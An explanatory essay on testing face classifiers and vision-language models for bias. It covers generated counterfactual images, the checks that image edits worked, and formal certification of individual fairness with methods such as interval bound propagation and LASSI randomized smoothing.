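Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, tested their CelebA smile classifier on faces from a generator G. The generator turns a latent code z, a list of 128 random numbers, into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. Similar codes usually produce similar faces, so small changes to the code alter the face gradually. The test works as follows:

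1. Train the generator on CelebA, then train an encoder to estimate the latent code behind any picture.
2. Choose an attribute, such as heavy makeup. Run the encoder on CelebA pictures to get 800 codes for faces that have the attribute and 800 for faces that don't.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of codes. Its boundary is a flat surface in latent space, the space of all possible codes.
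4. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary and scale it to length 1. This is the attribute vector d.
5. Draw a random code z and generate the pictures G(z) and G(z + λd). A positive λ adds the attribute and a negative λ removes it.
6. Run the smile classifier f on both pictures, and average the change in score over many random codes:

S(λd) = E[f(G(z + λd)) − f(G(z))].

Suppose codes had only two numbers, and the linear classifier predicted makeup whenever 3z₁ + 4z₂ was more than 2. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). For a face with the code (1, −1), the sum is −1, so the classifier predicts no makeup. A full step along d leads to (1.6, −0.2), where the sum is 4, so the new picture should show the same face with makeup. If the smile score rises from 0.42 to 0.55, the increase of 0.13 is included in the average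 over all faces.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so Denton and colleagues also counted how often the label changed, separately for faces the classifier had first labelled "smiling" and "not smiling".

They also had to keep smiles out of the attribute vectors. If people with makeup smile more in CelebA, the linear classifier will partly separate smiling faces from the others, and a step along d will add a smile too. To prevent this, they used the same proportion of smiling faces, and of faces labeled Male, in both sets of pictures.

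### What changed the smile labels

The table gives the share of labels that changed after a full step towards each attribute.

| Attribute added | "Smiling" became "not smiling" (percent) | "Not smiling" became "smiling" (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Heavy makeup | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| No beard | 0.8 | 11.8 |
| Goatee | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Stubble | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| Youth | 7.0 | 2.6 |

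Adding features that CelebA associates with women mostly changed the classifier's output from "not smiling" to "smiling," while adding facial hair mostly did the reverse. This fits the classifier's errors on real photographs, where it missed more of the men's smiles and reported more false smiles on women. Half-smiles in the women's photographs can't fully explain the pattern, because the mouth looked nearly the same before and after the edit in the generated pairs.

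The attributes can't be ranked from the table, since a step of length 1 may add a lot of lipstick but take only a few years off a face. It is also unclear how much of each change comes from the named attribute. Denton and colleagues acknowledged that a step towards heavy makeup sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, because these features are correlated in CelebA. The vector for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth, so they concluded that it revealed nothing meaningful about bias.

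They decided not to make a vector from the Male label because using the label would mean treating gender as binary and obvious from a face, and CelebA shows a narrow, Hollywood range of gender expression. A "Male" vector would have changed whatever features annotators associated with men in CelebA. They argued that presenting the result as a change of gender would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way, and they recommended editing mostly objective features instead. Such edits can still change how gender appears in the pictures, because the makeup vector can change many of the same features.

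### Keeping the other features the same

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to separate such features when testing gender classifiers. They paid people to rate 5,000 generated faces for skin tone, hair length, age and other attributes, and used the ratings to compute a vector for each attribute. They then removed the part of each vector that would change the other rated attributes. In the two-number example, suppose hair length depends only on z₁. A step along (0.6, 0.8) lengthens the hair because it raises z₁ by 0.6. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.8), which adds makeup without changing hair length.

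The researchers used the corrected vectors to generate 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these pictures too, and the researchers treated the ratings, rather than the attributes the generator was supposed to produce, as the truth. They discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, along with children and teenagers, which left 5,335 pictures. The whole project used about 520,000 ratings, which took roughly 10 hours to collect and cost about $6,000 at 1.2 cents each.

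Two gender classifiers trained for the study made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women when tested on a replica of the *Gender Shades* portraits. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and apparent gender all affected them. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so a classifier that often misclassifies short-haired women will seem to misclassify women because of dark skin. The remedy would then be to add more training pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

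The matching was imperfect, though. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, which may be why long hair didn't increase errors on men. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had rated earrings, so the analysis couldn't correct for them. Earrings may have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and hidden a real effect of skin tone. Thong and colleagues later found that skin tone had some effect on other gender classifiers, so its negligible effect here may also be specific to the two classifiers tested.

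Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to software that compares two faces. They started from 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, one male and one female for each of three appearances (Black, East Asian and White). They then varied pose, lighting, age and expression to produce 10,200 pictures. A generated face has no identity, so nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person. The three public research models they tested were generally most accurate on White faces.

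This experiment compares error rates between matched groups. It doesn't test f(x) = f(x′), because changing a face's apparent race also makes it look like a different person. Another weakness is that Liang and colleagues computed the race and gender vectors from an automatic classifier's labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided such labels because the classifier's biases would affect the edits.

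ImageCFGen, the method introduced in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, uses a causal diagram to determine what else changes when an attribute is edited. It follows the three steps for calculating a counterfactual, using an encoder to infer the background factors as a code and a generator to draw the altered picture. If the diagram has an arrow from age to grey hair, making a face older also turns its hair grey, whereas the method of Balakrishnan and colleagues would keep the hair colour fixed if people had rated it. Keeping the hair colour fixed shows whether a classifier responds to wrinkles. If the diagram is right, letting it change shows how the classifier would treat the person in old age. In tests with ImageCFGen, a standard CelebA classifier was biased with respect to skin and hair colour.

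### A statistical test for chest X-rays

Human raters can't check whether an edit to a chest X-ray has changed the patient's race, because even radiologists generally can't see race in X-rays. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) relied on a statistical test instead. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model produces an X-ray from a race label A and a code Z. They trained Z to carry as little information about race as possible.

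Let Ŷ be the diagnostic model's output. For each code z, g(a, z) is the average output for race a, and h(z) is the average over all races. If race makes no difference, g and h are equal. The test checks whether

E[Ŷ · g(A, Z)] = E[Ŷ · h(Z)].

The left side exceeds the right by the average squared difference between g and h, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel. Suppose half the patients with a certain code are Black and half are White, and the model reports fluid around the lungs for 70 percent of the Black patients and 50 percent of the White ones. Then h is 0.6 and its square is 0.36, while the average square of g is (0.49 + 0.25)/2 = 0.37. The difference, 0.01, is the square of 0.1, the gap between each group's rate and the average. A t-test then checks whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

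Ma and colleagues tried this on 100 classifiers for each of two large X-ray collections. The results tracked a measure of counterfactual invariance more closely than tests of demographic parity or equal error rates did. For two conditions, those two group tests flagged almost all of the classifiers, including those that were largely invariant.

The method assumes that Z captures every relevant feature of the X-ray other than race, and Ma and colleagues concede that nobody has adequately proved this. If Z left out heart size and average heart size differed between the groups, a model that properly responded to heart size would seem to respond to race. On real X-rays, their measure of invariance also depends on Z, so its agreement with the test can't confirm the assumption. Their results on artificial data, where they knew the true equations, are better evidence that the statistics work.

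### Editing only the face in real photographs

Recent audits often start from real photographs and tell a general-purpose image editor what to change. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose 48 photographs of people at work, eight each of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, one male and one female for each of five appearances (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). They instructed it to edit only the face and to preserve the clothes, pose, background, expression and approximate age.

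The researchers then showed vision-language models two versions of the same photograph. They asked which person seemed to have the higher income, which seemed more educated, and which the model would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each photograph had 45 pairs, which gave 2,160 comparisons per question. The researchers showed each model every pair in both orders and counted a comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. This excluded 19 percent of the comparisons overall and 35 percent of those about directions, mostly because a model refused to answer.

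The table shows how far, on average, the results were from an even split when one demographic group faced another. A value of 0 means each group won half the time, and 50 means one group always won.

| Model | Income | Education | Asking for directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42 | 39 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 42 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 39 | 18 | 26 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 38 | 25 | 29 |

The models usually picked men as the higher earners and women as the people to ask for directions. White men often won the income comparisons, while Black women lost most of theirs. GPT-5 and Gemini tended to favour men on education, and the other two models were less consistent.

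These figures overstate how biased the models would be in ordinary use, because the models were instructed to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements were socially undesirable. The answers show that the models can apply stereotypes to faces when prompted for them, but they don't show whether the models would do so when assessing a job applicant.

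Two other tasks had no such instruction. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to estimate a person's salary band from one portrait, the same four models gave men higher salaries on average. A fifth, DeepSeek-VL2, showed little difference between groups, but it wasn't useful because it often gave the same answer whatever the picture.

In the most realistic task, a model saw a job title, a short biography and a portrait, and recommended a salary. Race had a statistically significant effect in all six occupations for Llama, three for Gemini and one for GPT-5. Gender had a significant effect in one occupation for Llama, two for Gemini and none for GPT-5. GPT-5's one significant result in 12 tests is about what chance would produce. GPT-5 had strongly favoured some groups in the comparisons, so its behaviour seems to depend heavily on the question and on whether it has relevant information.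 All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Clothes, hair and age

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of features. They generated 500 faces and made about 50 edits to each, such as adding glasses or a tattoo or changing the hairstyle. Six open models then had to choose one description from each of 25 pairs, such as "competent" or "incompetent" and "wealthy" or "poor".

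Clothing style changed the answers most, especially on wealth and stylishness, while changes to hair colour and skin blemishes had almost no effect. Among the unedited faces, the answers varied about twice as much with age and body type as with ethnicity or gender. An audit limited to ethnicity and gender would have missed the largest differences.

The original portraits showed only the head and shoulders, but the clothing edits required a full-body view, so part of the measured effect of clothing may come from the new framing. A full-body picture of the same person in plain clothes would have been a better baseline.

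### What a changed score can mean

If an edit changes the score, the classifier may be using the attribute. But the edit may also have changed something the classifier should use, such as the mouth, or made the picture look unnatural in a way that affects the classifier. If the score doesn't change, the classifier may ignore the attribute, or the edit may have missed the cue the classifier uses.

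Current image editors often make unintended changes, and these don't affect all groups equally. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors on 84 portraits with 20 instructions, such as making the person look like a doctor or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned skin tone, yet 62 to 71 percent of the results had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black people and 44 percent for White people. An auditor who used such an editor to add a doctor's coat could easily mistake a classifier's response to lighter skin for a response to the coat, and would make this mistake more often for some groups than others.

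Those percentages come from two AI models that scored the pictures. Human raters also found that the change in skin tone varied by race, but they saw less lightening on average. On a sample of 500 pictures, they gave the three editors average scores of about 3.2, where 3 means no change, while the AI models gave 3.5 to 3.6. The human raters were also less likely to think the requested edit had worked. Seo and colleagues reduced unwanted changes in apparent race in one editor by adding a description of the person's skin, features and hair to the instruction.

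Human raters can therefore catch many bad edits before an audit begins, as Jung and colleagues did when they discarded most of their edited CelebA faces. The raters should judge whether the intended attribute changed, whether the expression and other relevant features stayed the same, and whether the picture looks real. They can't see every artefact that might affect a network, so an audit also needs edits that should make no difference. An auditor can run a picture through the editor without asking for any change, or recolour the wall. If adding makeup raises the average smile score by 0.08 and recolouring the wall raises it by 0.07, the makeup itself probably has little effect. Similarly, Kolli and colleagues found that changing hair colour had a tiny effect, which suggests that editing a face doesn't by itself change the outputs much. Denton and colleagues could have used a step of length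 1 in a random direction as their comparison.

Another check is to repeat the audit with a different editor. Chen and colleagues did this for the salary and education questions on 12 of their photographs, using an OpenAI editor. The overall spread of answers was similar, but the direction of the gaps within occupations was less reliable. For Gemini's estimates of men's and women's salaries, the two editors agreed on the direction only half the time, no better than chance. Some disagreement is likely by chance with two photographs per occupation, but one editor still doesn't provide enough evidence for claims about bias in a single occupation.

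Chen and colleagues also used software to look for changed expressions and found them in 12 percent of the edited pictures. When they excluded those pictures, the pattern of answers about whom to ask for directions stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that changed smiles didn't produce the pattern.

Unchanged scores need different checks, because the edit may not have worked. Some generators fail to produce unusual combinations of features. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editor that follows the correlations in CelebA. It added beards to women in only 1.3 percent of attempts, compared with 75 percent for an older method. An auditor who didn't look at the pictures might conclude that a smile classifier ignores beards on women, when hardly any of the women had beards.

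A model may fail to recognise an attribute even when the edit is successful. In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) checked for this by asking vision-language models to identify the attribute shown in each picture. The models were right 90 to 95 percent of the time, so their biased answers to other questions were not due to misreading the picture. The same check is useful when an edit doesn't change a model's answers, because the model may have failed to recognise the attribute rather than ignored it.

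An auditor can't put such questions to a smile classifier, but can use the same editor to turn a neutral mouth into a smile. If the classifier's score barely changes, the edits may be too weak to test anything. Even strong edits can't cover every cue, and Balakrishnan and colleagues noted that we can't yet tell which faces a given generator can't produce. A mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same output for every picture along an attribute vector also applies only to faces the generator can make.

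## Writing the requirement so that it can be proved

Edited pictures can show that a smile classifier responds to skin tone, but they can't show that it never does. A face can have infinitely many shades between its lightest and darkest versions, and an auditor can try only some of them. A proof could cover them all, but first someone has to define exactly which pictures must get the same label. The similarity set of a photograph x, written S(x), contains all the altered versions of x that a requirement covers. For a classifier M, the specification is then

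M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in S(x).

This is the weaker form of the invariance requirement because it applies to the label, not the score. A certificate is a proof that M meets the specification for a given photograph, though some certificates hold only with a stated probability.

### Tests and proofs

Let t measure how far an editor has moved a face along some attribute, from −1 to 1. Suppose a smiling person's score falls below 0.5 only when t is between 0.30 and 0.45. An auditor who tries nine evenly spaced values will test 0.25 and 0.50 and miss the violation. Trying more values would catch this one, but a narrower dip could still fall between them. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) warn in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* that failing to find discrimination generally doesn't guarantee that a network is fair.

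A proof has to cover the whole range at once. One common technique is interval bound propagation, which Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) use in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. It computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each number in the network. Suppose a tiny network computes u = 2 + t and v = 2 − t, and then the score 0.1(u + v) + 0.2. If t is between −0.4 and 0.4, both u and v are between 1.6 and 2.4, so the score is between 0.52 and 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the label is "smiling" for every t in that range.

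The technique can also fail to certify a classifier that meets the specification, so a missing certificate is not evidence of unfairness. When t ranges from −1 to 1, u and v each range from 1 to 3, and the computed range for the score is 0.4 to 0.8. The true score is always 0.6, because v falls by as much as u rises, but interval bounds treat the two as independent.

### Similar applicants in a table

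Similarity is easiest to define for tabular data. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović et al., 2020) defines it with a logical formula. In the paper's main example, two people are similar if their records match on every categorical attribute except race and differ by at most α on each numerical attribute, such as income. Anyone can read such a formula and object to it, and a computer can instantly check whether two records satisfy it.

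If the formula allowed only race to differ, a developer could satisfy the specification by deleting the race column, although other columns might still reveal race. The tolerance α makes the requirement harder to prove because it puts infinitely many records into each similarity set. It also means that no useful classifier can pass for everyone, since some applicants will always be just above the cutoff while others with almost the same income are just below it.

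Ruoss and colleagues divided the work among three parties. A regulator writes the formula. A data producer trains an encoder that gives similar people similar representations, and computes how far any similar person's representation can be from a given person's. A data consumer, such as a lender, trains a classifier on the representations and proves that its answer stays the same within that distance of the person's representation. The lender doesn't need to know the formula or see the original records. The producer and the lender both use a solver that finds exact answers for small networks but becomes too slow for large ones.

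Much of the recent work still concerns tabular data. PyFair, a program by Huang and colleagues, joins two copies of a network so that they share every input column except the sensitive ones, then searches for a record on which their outputs differ. If it checks every path through the joined network without finding one, it proves that no violation exists. It often runs out of time first, which leaves the result inconclusive, because the number of paths grows very quickly with the network's size.

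Ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, cite an earlier study in which a verifier found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers and could not decide about the other 6. They propose starting with a network that a verifier has already proved fair, which is easy to get when the network doesn't yet have to be accurate. On records of criminal defendants, their starting network was right 55.6 percent of the time. During training, they randomly replace some people's recorded sensitive attributes, at a rate meant to keep the updates from favouring any group. Their argument concerns the expected effect of small updates, so a cautious developer would still run a verifier on the finished network.

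Ma and colleagues repair a network after training instead. They first narrow the interval bounds for similar people, then have a solver find a small change to the final layer that makes the label provably constant. They repaired the network for the similarity sets of 100 people at a time. On average, 9.2 percent of these people failed the specification before the repair, and none did afterwards. The proof covers only those 100 people, but across the four full datasets, the share of people whose label depended on the sensitive attribute also fell, from 10.6 to 0.4 percent on average. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points.

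None of these formulas has a useful equivalent for photographs, which have no column for skin tone. Setting a tolerance for each pixel doesn't help either, because a small tolerance keeps the skin nearly the same colour, while the similarity set for a large one will include pictures in which someone has painted over the smile.

### A line of faces

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) solves this by defining similarity in a generator's latent space. Its method, LASSI, uses the generator Glow, whose encoder and decoder are exact inverses, so each photograph x has one code z, and decoding z returns exactly x. Many other generators either have no efficient encoder or return a slightly different face.

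Given an attribute vector a, the similarity set is

S(x) = {z + t·a, with |t| ≤ ε}.

This is a straight line segment centred on the photograph's code. Decoding the points along it produces a smooth series of faces, for example from less pale to more pale. In the main experiments, a was the average code of faces with the attribute minus the average code of faces without it, and ε was 1, so the segment extended the full length of a in each direction.

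For several attributes, each vector has its own t, and the squares of these values may add up to at most ε². If ε is 1, a face that moves a full step in skin tone, age and hair colour at once is outside the set, because the squares add up to 3. If all three change equally, each can move at most 0.58 of a step.

LASSI then trains a network R to turn each code into a representation of 512 numbers. For each training photograph, it picks ten random points z₁, …, z₁₀ on the segment and finds the one whose representation is furthest from the original's. The training penalty is

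L_task + λ · max ‖R(z) − R(zᵢ)‖,

where L_task is again the penalty for wrong labels and λ, usually 0.05, sets how much the second term counts. This pulls the representations of similar faces together. It doesn't prove anything, because ten points are only a sample, so Peychev and colleagues added a separate procedure for issuing certificates.

### Two rounds of smoothing

Smoothing means running a network many times on randomly altered inputs and combining the results. It works for networks of any size, because it treats the network as a black box. To certify one photograph, LASSI does the following:

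1. Encode the photograph as z.
2. Add random amounts of the attribute to z, thousands of times, and run R on each result. Find a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Its centre, r, is the smoothed representation.
3. Compute a spread d, the furthest that the smoothed representation could be from r for any face on the segment.
4. Add random noise to r 100,000 times and run a simple classifier C on each result. The most common label is the answer.
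5. Compute the radius around r within which this answer can't change. If d is smaller than the radius, issue a certificate.

Step 3 is possible because nearby points on the segment produce overlapping random samples. The random amounts have a standard deviation of 0.65, so moving a full step shifts them by about 1.5 standard deviations. Any ball that holds about 94 percent of the outputs at one end of that step also holds at least half of the outputs at the other end, so the two smoothed representations can't be very far apart.

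The radius in step 5 has a simple formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, the radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a normal distribution. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

Suppose σ is 2.5 and the trials show that at least 99 percent of the noisy copies are labelled "smiling". The radius is then 2.5 × 2.33, or about 5.8. If the spread is 4, every face on the segment has a smoothed representation within the radius, so the photograph gets a certificate. Even at a distance of 4, at least 77 percent of the noisy copies would be labelled "smiling". If the spread were 8, the photograph would get no certificate, although every face on the segment might still get the same label.

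Real spreads can be much larger. In the tuning experiments, ordinary training produced an average spread of 8.2 for youth and 33.4 for pale skin. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. For σ = 5 that limit is 19, far too small for the typical pale-skin segment. For σ = 10 it is 38, but a radius of 33.4 would require at least 99.96 percent of the copies to agree. Increasing the noise further makes agreement rarer and reduces accuracy, so the practical solution is to train R to reduce the spread.

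The random samples in either round could be misleading, so the certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9 percent rather than with certainty. It applies only to the smoothed model, so a company that used R and C without the smoothing would have no guarantee. Smoothing took up to 6 seconds per photograph on the researchers' graphics cards.

### What training for certificates achieved

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 CelebA photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels. They compared it with ordinary training and with training on data that also included random faces from each segment. The table gives smile detection results in percent, averaged over five runs.

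| Attribute varied | Certified: ordinary | Certified: faces added | Certified: LASSI | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: faces added | Accuracy: LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6 | 12.2 | 98.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| Youth | 38.2 | 43.0 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Blond hair | 3.4 | 9.4 | 94.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4 | 13.7 | 91.3 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
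| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0 | 3.6 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.5 |

For pale skin, LASSI raised the share of certified photographs from 0.6 to 98.0 percent, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. When the researchers checked only the two ends of each segment, the ordinarily trained network gave both the same label as the original for 78.4 percent of the photographs. At least 21.6 percent therefore violated the specification, and most of the rest were merely unproved. LASSI passed the same check for 99.6 percent, so the real improvement is large but much smaller than the increase in certificates.

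The small loss of accuracy also depends on the comparison, since all three methods in the table work from Glow's codes and add noise. A standard network trained directly on the photographs detected smiles with 90.9 percent accuracy, so switching from it to LASSI would reduce accuracy by about 5 points.

The certificates were reliable. Across 150 combinations of method, task, attribute and run, the researchers found only eight in which a certified photograph got a different label at one end of its segment, and each of the eight had only one such photograph. One error in 312, or about 0.3 percent, is well below the 1.1 percent that the stated probability allows.

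Larger pictures, at 128 by 128 pixels, were harder to certify. Ordinary training still produced no certificates for pale skin, and LASSI certified 70.6 percent of photographs, with a standard deviation of 14.2 percentage points between runs. The researchers had kept the settings they chose for smaller pictures, so better tuning might help.

LASSI also worked when the producer didn't know what the representation would be used for. The researchers trained R to preserve the information in the code rather than to detect smiles, and then trained classifiers for seven tasks, including wavy hair and an open mouth. For pale skin, they certified between 91 and 94 percent of photographs on each task. A regulator could therefore approve one representation for many uses, which was the purpose of the three-party arrangement.

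### The same network under another specification

The number of certificates depends heavily on the method used to compute the attribute vector. Peychev and colleagues repeated the smile experiment with Denton and colleagues' method, which uses the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary. They set the vector's length to 1 and ε to 10. The table gives the share of photographs certified after ordinary training.

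| Attribute varied | Difference of averages, ε = 1 (percent) | Perpendicular to the boundary, ε = 10 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6 | 34.0 |
| Youth | 38.2 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair | 3.4 | 71.4 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4 | 11.5 |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0 | 23.7 |

The segments are of similar length despite the very different values of ε. The average difference for pale skin is 11.5 units long, so the first segment extends 11.5 units in each direction and the second extends 10. For youth, the second segment is longer than the first, 10 units against 7.8, yet the share of certified photographs nearly doubled. The direction of the vector must therefore account for much of the difference in results. With a third kind of vector, which allows for correlations between the attribute and smiling, ordinary training for pale skin produced certificates for 89.0 percent of photographs.

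This may be because the difference of averages picks up correlated features, perhaps including the smile itself. LASSI's accuracy barely fell, so the vector probably didn't change smiles much. Even so, a score of 0.6 percent could partly reflect a bad specification rather than a biased classifier.

With the perpendicular vector, adding generated faces to the training data certified 90.3 percent of photographs for pale skin, and LASSI certified 98.8 percent. LASSI's lead was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 85.8 under the first specification.

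### What the certificate covers

The theorem behind LASSI applies to points on one segment in Glow's latent space. If someone photographed the same person again, after a summer outdoors or in different light, the new picture's latent code would almost certainly lie off that segment. The second photograph might get its own certificate, but the theorem does not guarantee that both photographs would get the same label.

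The theorem also can't show that the faces on the segment differ only in skin tone. People have to judge that by looking at the decoded pictures. If the faces gain makeup as they become paler, LASSI has certified invariance to skin tone and makeup changing together. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that a segment may also leave out pictures that people would consider similar.

The range of the attribute needs checking too. Only 4.3 percent of the CelebA training faces have the label Pale Skin. For a typical face without it, a full step towards the attribute reaches roughly the skin tone of the average pale face, but an equal step the other way may not reach dark skin. A certificate for "pale skin" could therefore leave out the comparison between light and dark skin that most people would expect in a test for racial bias.

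The researchers used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn objects, to test whether certificates can be valid beyond the generator's own pictures. The dataset shows each object at 15 orientations, so the true similarity set is known. They trained networks to name an object's colour on data in which colour was correlated with orientation. After ordinary training, the network gave different answers for the same object at different orientations in 69.3 percent of test cases. With LASSI, this happened in 0.3 percent, or one case in 300, and LASSI had certified none of the pictures in that case.

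This is good evidence that the method works when the generator has learned the right transformation, but it is weaker evidence about faces, because turning an object is a much clearer change than altering a person's skin tone. No dataset contains photographs of the same people with different natural skin tones, so nobody can repeat the check for skin tone.

### Other ways to certify changes in pictures

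*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses words to specify the change. Vision-language models place pictures and text in a shared space, so a text prompt can define a direction there. The method calculates how far a picture can move in that direction before its label changes. Unlike earlier methods that worked in a generator's latent space, it doesn't need enough suitable pictures to train a generator. But the change happens in the model's internal space, so there is no altered face for people to inspect. Someone also still has to choose the words that define the direction, just as earlier methods required choosing a vector.

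Other changes are all-or-nothing. A person either wears glasses or doesn't, so two pictures are enough to check that feature, but 20 such features have more than a million combinations. For such features, *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) randomly flips the concepts behind generated images and computes how large a change in concepts the smoothed classifier can provably withstand.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) derives the directions from data, which removes the need to choose an attribute and the chance to choose a convenient one. For each photograph, the method finds the 500 most similar ones in a collection, measures how these vary, and adds more noise in the directions where they vary most. This produces a certificate for a whole region of pictures around the original.

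The CelebA pictures show changes in skin tone and hair, but also in the mouth and the smile. A smile classifier should respond to some of these changes, so a certificate that covers them all may be undesirable. The method is designed for robustness to ordinary variation, and to adapt it to fairness, someone would have to decide which directions to exclude.

### A constant classifier passes

A program that gives every face the same label meets the specification, just as it meets Dwork and colleagues' condition, so it would get a certificate for every photograph. Zhang and Sun's simplest example of a provably fair network is one with a constant output.

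The problem can arise by accident. Niazi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary smoothing, which adds equal noise to every pixel. At high noise levels, ordinary smoothing gave correct, certified labels for 45 of 100 test faces, but the noise had hidden the smiles and the smoothed classifier was certifying only "not smiling". Their method gave correct, certified labels for 86 faces at the same noise setting, although its noise was much weaker overall. When they made the noise equally strong, ordinary smoothing still gave correct, certified labels for only 47.

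Reporting the share of photographs that are both correctly classified and certified makes a constant classifier easier to detect. Peychev and colleagues reported the two figures separately, with 85.9 percent classified correctly and 98.0 percent certified, so at least 83.9 percent must be both. A constant classifier would be right for at most 52.6 percent of the smile photographs, so LASSI was detecting smiles.

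LASSI's results for earrings are less impressive. Since 78.2 percent of the test faces had none, a program that always answered "no earrings" would be 78.2 percent accurate and fully certified. When the researchers varied makeup, LASSI certified 98.7 percent of photographs and was 82.3 percent accurate, about 4 points more than the constant program. For unbalanced tasks like this, developers should report certified accuracy separately for each label, as Niazi and colleagues did.

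### Who should choose the generator, the vector and ε

Peychev and colleagues leave all three choices to the regulator. The strongest reason is that a company could otherwise improve its score without changing its classifier, by switching to a vector that is easier to certify or by reducing ε. With ε = 0, the similarity set contains only the original photograph, so every classifier passes. With a very large ε, the decoded faces stop looking real, and how a classifier labels them matters little.

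A regulator probably lacks the expertise to build a generator, so it could reasonably ask an independent laboratory to do it. The laboratory should fix the specification before it sees any company's results, and publish the decoded faces so that people with a range of skin tones can check them. Peychev and colleagues inspected their own pictures to confirm that they looked realistic with ε = 1, and they recommend more extensive inspection in future. If the laboratory published everything, companies could train their classifiers to pass on one particular segment. Testing with several generators and vectors, some of them secret, would make this harder.

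People can still disagree about what the vector should include after inspecting it. Peychev and colleagues avoided the label Male because of the harmful stereotypes it might perpetuate, but they used a vector for "Race=Black" from FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race. When they trained a network to predict whether a person was under 30, LASSI raised the share of certified photographs from 5.7 to 95.0 percent and accuracy from 69.0 to 72.0 percent. The vector was the average code of faces that annotators had labelled Black minus the average for everyone else, so it could include face shape and hairstyle as well as skin tone. Someone who thinks hairstyle is part of what race means in a society might want it in the similarity set, while someone who wants to isolate skin tone would remove it. A regulator would have to choose between these definitions before anyone could prove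 that a classifier met the requirement.
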